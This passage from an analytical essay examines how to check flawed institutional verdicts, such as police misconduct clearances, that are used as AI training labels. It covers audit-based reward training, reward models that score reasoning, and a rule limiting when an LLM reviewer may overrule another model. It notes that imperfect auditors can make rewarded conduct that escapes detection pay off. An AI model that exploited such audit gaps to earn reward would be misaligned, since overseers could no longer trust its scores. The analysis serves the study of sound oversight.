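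Partly competent auditors could make matters worse. Suppose they recognise every false clearance when the force was filmed but none when it wasn't. With a 20% audit rate and a fine of 5, the average reward for type A drops to 0.89 while type B keeps its 0.98, so the advantage of unfilmed force grows from four points to nearly nine. This is an inference from a calculation, not an experimental result, but it is a reason to measure auditors' accuracy on each kind of case before basing rewards on their findings.

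### Rewarding the reasons

A developer could also reward a model for giving good reasons, not just for reaching the right verdict. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on decisions under written rules, such as whether a policy or contract clause applies. It checked whether each answer stated the required conditions, connected them to the correct rules and evidence, and combined them properly. The paper calls this stated support a warrant. In one example, two answers reject the same claim. One gives a missed deadline as the reason, despite a valid waiver of that deadline. The other accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy does not cover it.

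On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete warrants. Telling the models to cover every condition lowered this by only one or two percentage points. Other models were poor at noticing the gaps. Among correct answers, the best of 18 existing evaluators ranked a complete warrant above an incomplete one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model trained on labels for the warrants reached 69%, compared with 59% for one trained only on whether the answers were correct. The model trained on warrant labels still detected only a third of the incomplete warrants at the threshold that Zhao and colleagues used.

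A good argument can still be marked as an incomplete warrant, because the benchmark requires every listed condition even when one is enough to settle the case. More importantly for verdicts, an answer can count as complete only if it matches the reference decision, so a careful explanation of why an officer broke the rules would fail automatically if the reference decision was "justified".

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, train models that compare two answers and explain which is better. They score each explanation on whether its claims are sound, whether it covers the important issues, and whether it supports the verdict. They combine that quality score, Q, with a score O that is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

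total = (O + λQ) / (1 + λ), with λ between 0 and 1

The training improved both the judgments and the explanations. Before training, 21.5% of explanations contained a conclusion that did not follow from what came before it, and after training 3.3% did. When the researchers changed an important fact in an answer, one model's explanations reflected the change 89% of the time, up from 65%.

But the formula always ranks the labelled verdict first. If λ is 0.5, the worst possible explanation for the labelled verdict scores 0.67, and a perfect explanation for the opposite verdict scores 0.33. Sun and colleagues discard a case when all the sampled judgments disagree with the label. This is sensible when the labels are reliable, but when they are an institution's verdicts, the discarded cases may be some of the best candidates for re-review, because several attempts at reasoning from the evidence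 all reached a different conclusion from the official finding.

These checks would catch only some of the reasons written to justify a ratification. The Los Angeles watch commander's assessment of two TASER uses would probably fail, because its reasons contradict its verdict. The FBI's one-sided account of the Schultz shooting could pass, because the story is consistent when checked only against that account. Nobody has run either method on such files.

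The checks would be more useful if a developer applied them without the verdict. Sun and colleagues already have a model list the important issues before it sees any explanation. A department could have a model do the same with the raw evidence and then make the best case for each side. If the case for a breach is stronger than the official reasons for clearing the officer, the department could send the incident to independent re-review rather than relabel it.

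### Limiting when a reviewer may overrule

An additional reviewer can replace good decisions as well as bad ones. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) asked one language model to choose among seven options and a second to review the choice. Among the options that met a fixed requirement, the best was the one that did the most for everyone's welfare. Under one rule, the reviewer's recommendation became the decision. Under the other, which Ali calls an evidence gate, the reviewer could change the decision only by correctly showing that the original choice broke the requirement and the replacement did not.

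Reviewers with broad power spoiled 85 of 96 decisions in which the first choice was already the best, and this happened with both models Ali tested. The gate prevented all of these mistakes and, in these tasks, exactly repaired as many violations as broad power did. But in a second set of tasks, about funding public projects, the gate stopped reviewers from improving choices that were allowed but not the best. This lowered the share of best decisions in such cases by 51 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other.

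Telling the reviewers that they could keep a decision or refer it elsewhere was not a reliable substitute for the gate. With this instruction, one model kept all 48 correct choices, while the other replaced all of them.

Which rule is better depends on how often the first decision is correct, in breach of the requirement, or merely improvable. If π is the share of decisions in each state and δ is the gate's effect there, the overall effect is

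Δ = π_correct × δ_correct + π_breach × δ_breach + π_improvable × δ_improvable

An institution would have to re-review a sample to estimate these shares, and decide whose power to limit. In police discipline, it could limit appeals by letting an examiner overturn a finding against an officer only if the examiner identifies the rule or fact that the commission got wrong. Fewer correct findings would then be overturned. Limiting the commission's power to overrule the chief would instead leave some false clearances in place.

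The gate works best with rules that someone can check mechanically, such as a budget limit. A specific TASER directive comes fairly close, but "objective reasonableness" does not. Ali's tasks also had a known right answer, and the reviewers saw all the facts. If the facts that would prove a breach never reached the file, the gate would preserve the wrong verdict because nobody could produce the evidence it requires.

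### Evidence from outside the institution

Video, lawsuits and reports from victims can reveal errors without another review that starts from the official file. Each covers some cases better than others.

Video can contradict a written report, but it exists only when a camera was running and stayed in place. The footage may also differ from what the officer could see. A department that relies on video will correct its labels only for filmed force, and may then conclude that filmed force is getting worse.

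Lawsuit payouts, the outside check used in Chicago, are more informative about serious injuries than about illegal searches that hurt nobody. They also come years later, when the department's rules and staff may have changed.

Reports from victims can reveal cases that no official chose to pursue. Many developers treat arrests for violence as a fairly unbiased measure of who commits it. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) compared arrests with violent offences recorded by police in 16 American states from 2007 to 2016. The records included nearly 2.7 million simple assaults, each with one victim and one offender.

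Fogliato and colleagues found that the chance of arrest varied widely by place and type of crime. Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, white offenders generally had higher rates, largely because police made fewer arrests in areas where more offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. A developer who assumed that arrests always exaggerate offending by Black people would have corrected these labels in the wrong direction.

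This measure is incomplete too, because it leaves out crimes that nobody reported to the police. If distrust discourages people from both reporting crimes and helping to solve them, the missing crimes will be concentrated in the same areas as the missing arrests. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that these records alone are not enough to correct the bias.

Disagreement between measures can still help a department decide what to investigate. Suppose a misconduct model rates a group of officers as safe and internal findings support that rating, but the group faces many lawsuits. The findings may be too lenient, or the officers may work in units where mistakes often cause serious injury. Reviewing a random sample of the group's cleared cases would help distinguish these explanations.

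### Comparing the checks

If carefully re-reviewing one case takes a working day, re-reviewing 300 would occupy one person for more than a year. Most of the quicker checks can help identify which cases to examine, but reviewers need trusted judgments to tell whether those checks work.

| Check | Main cost | Error it can detect | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-review of a random sample | Hundreds of hours from skilled outsiders | False clearances and wrong adverse findings | Unreported incidents, and mistakes the new reviewers share |
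| Correction from a trusted sample | The re-reviews, plus statistical work | Average error in each kind of case sampled | Errors in rare kinds of case, and in the trusted labels |
| Random audits of everyone | Staff time, and a burden on people who did nothing wrong | Violations in cases nobody would have opened | Facts the auditor cannot find |
| Random audits in reward training | A trusted score for every audited answer | Conduct that earns reward without deserving it | Any conduct the auditor also wrongly approves |
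| Rewards for reasons | Reference reasons, or models that check the reasoning | Gaps and contradictions in the stated reasons | One-sided files and wrong reference verdicts |
| Evidence gate for reviewers | Some useful corrections | Reversals without proof of a breach | Wrong first decisions that no checkable rule covers |
| Video | Cameras, storage and viewing time | Reports that the footage contradicts | Unfilmed conduct |
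| Lawsuits | Years of delay, and work to link records | Serious harm that reviewers cleared | Misconduct with small damages or no willing plaintiff |
| Reports from victims | Collecting reports and checking them | Cases that officials did not pursue | Harm to people who stay silent |
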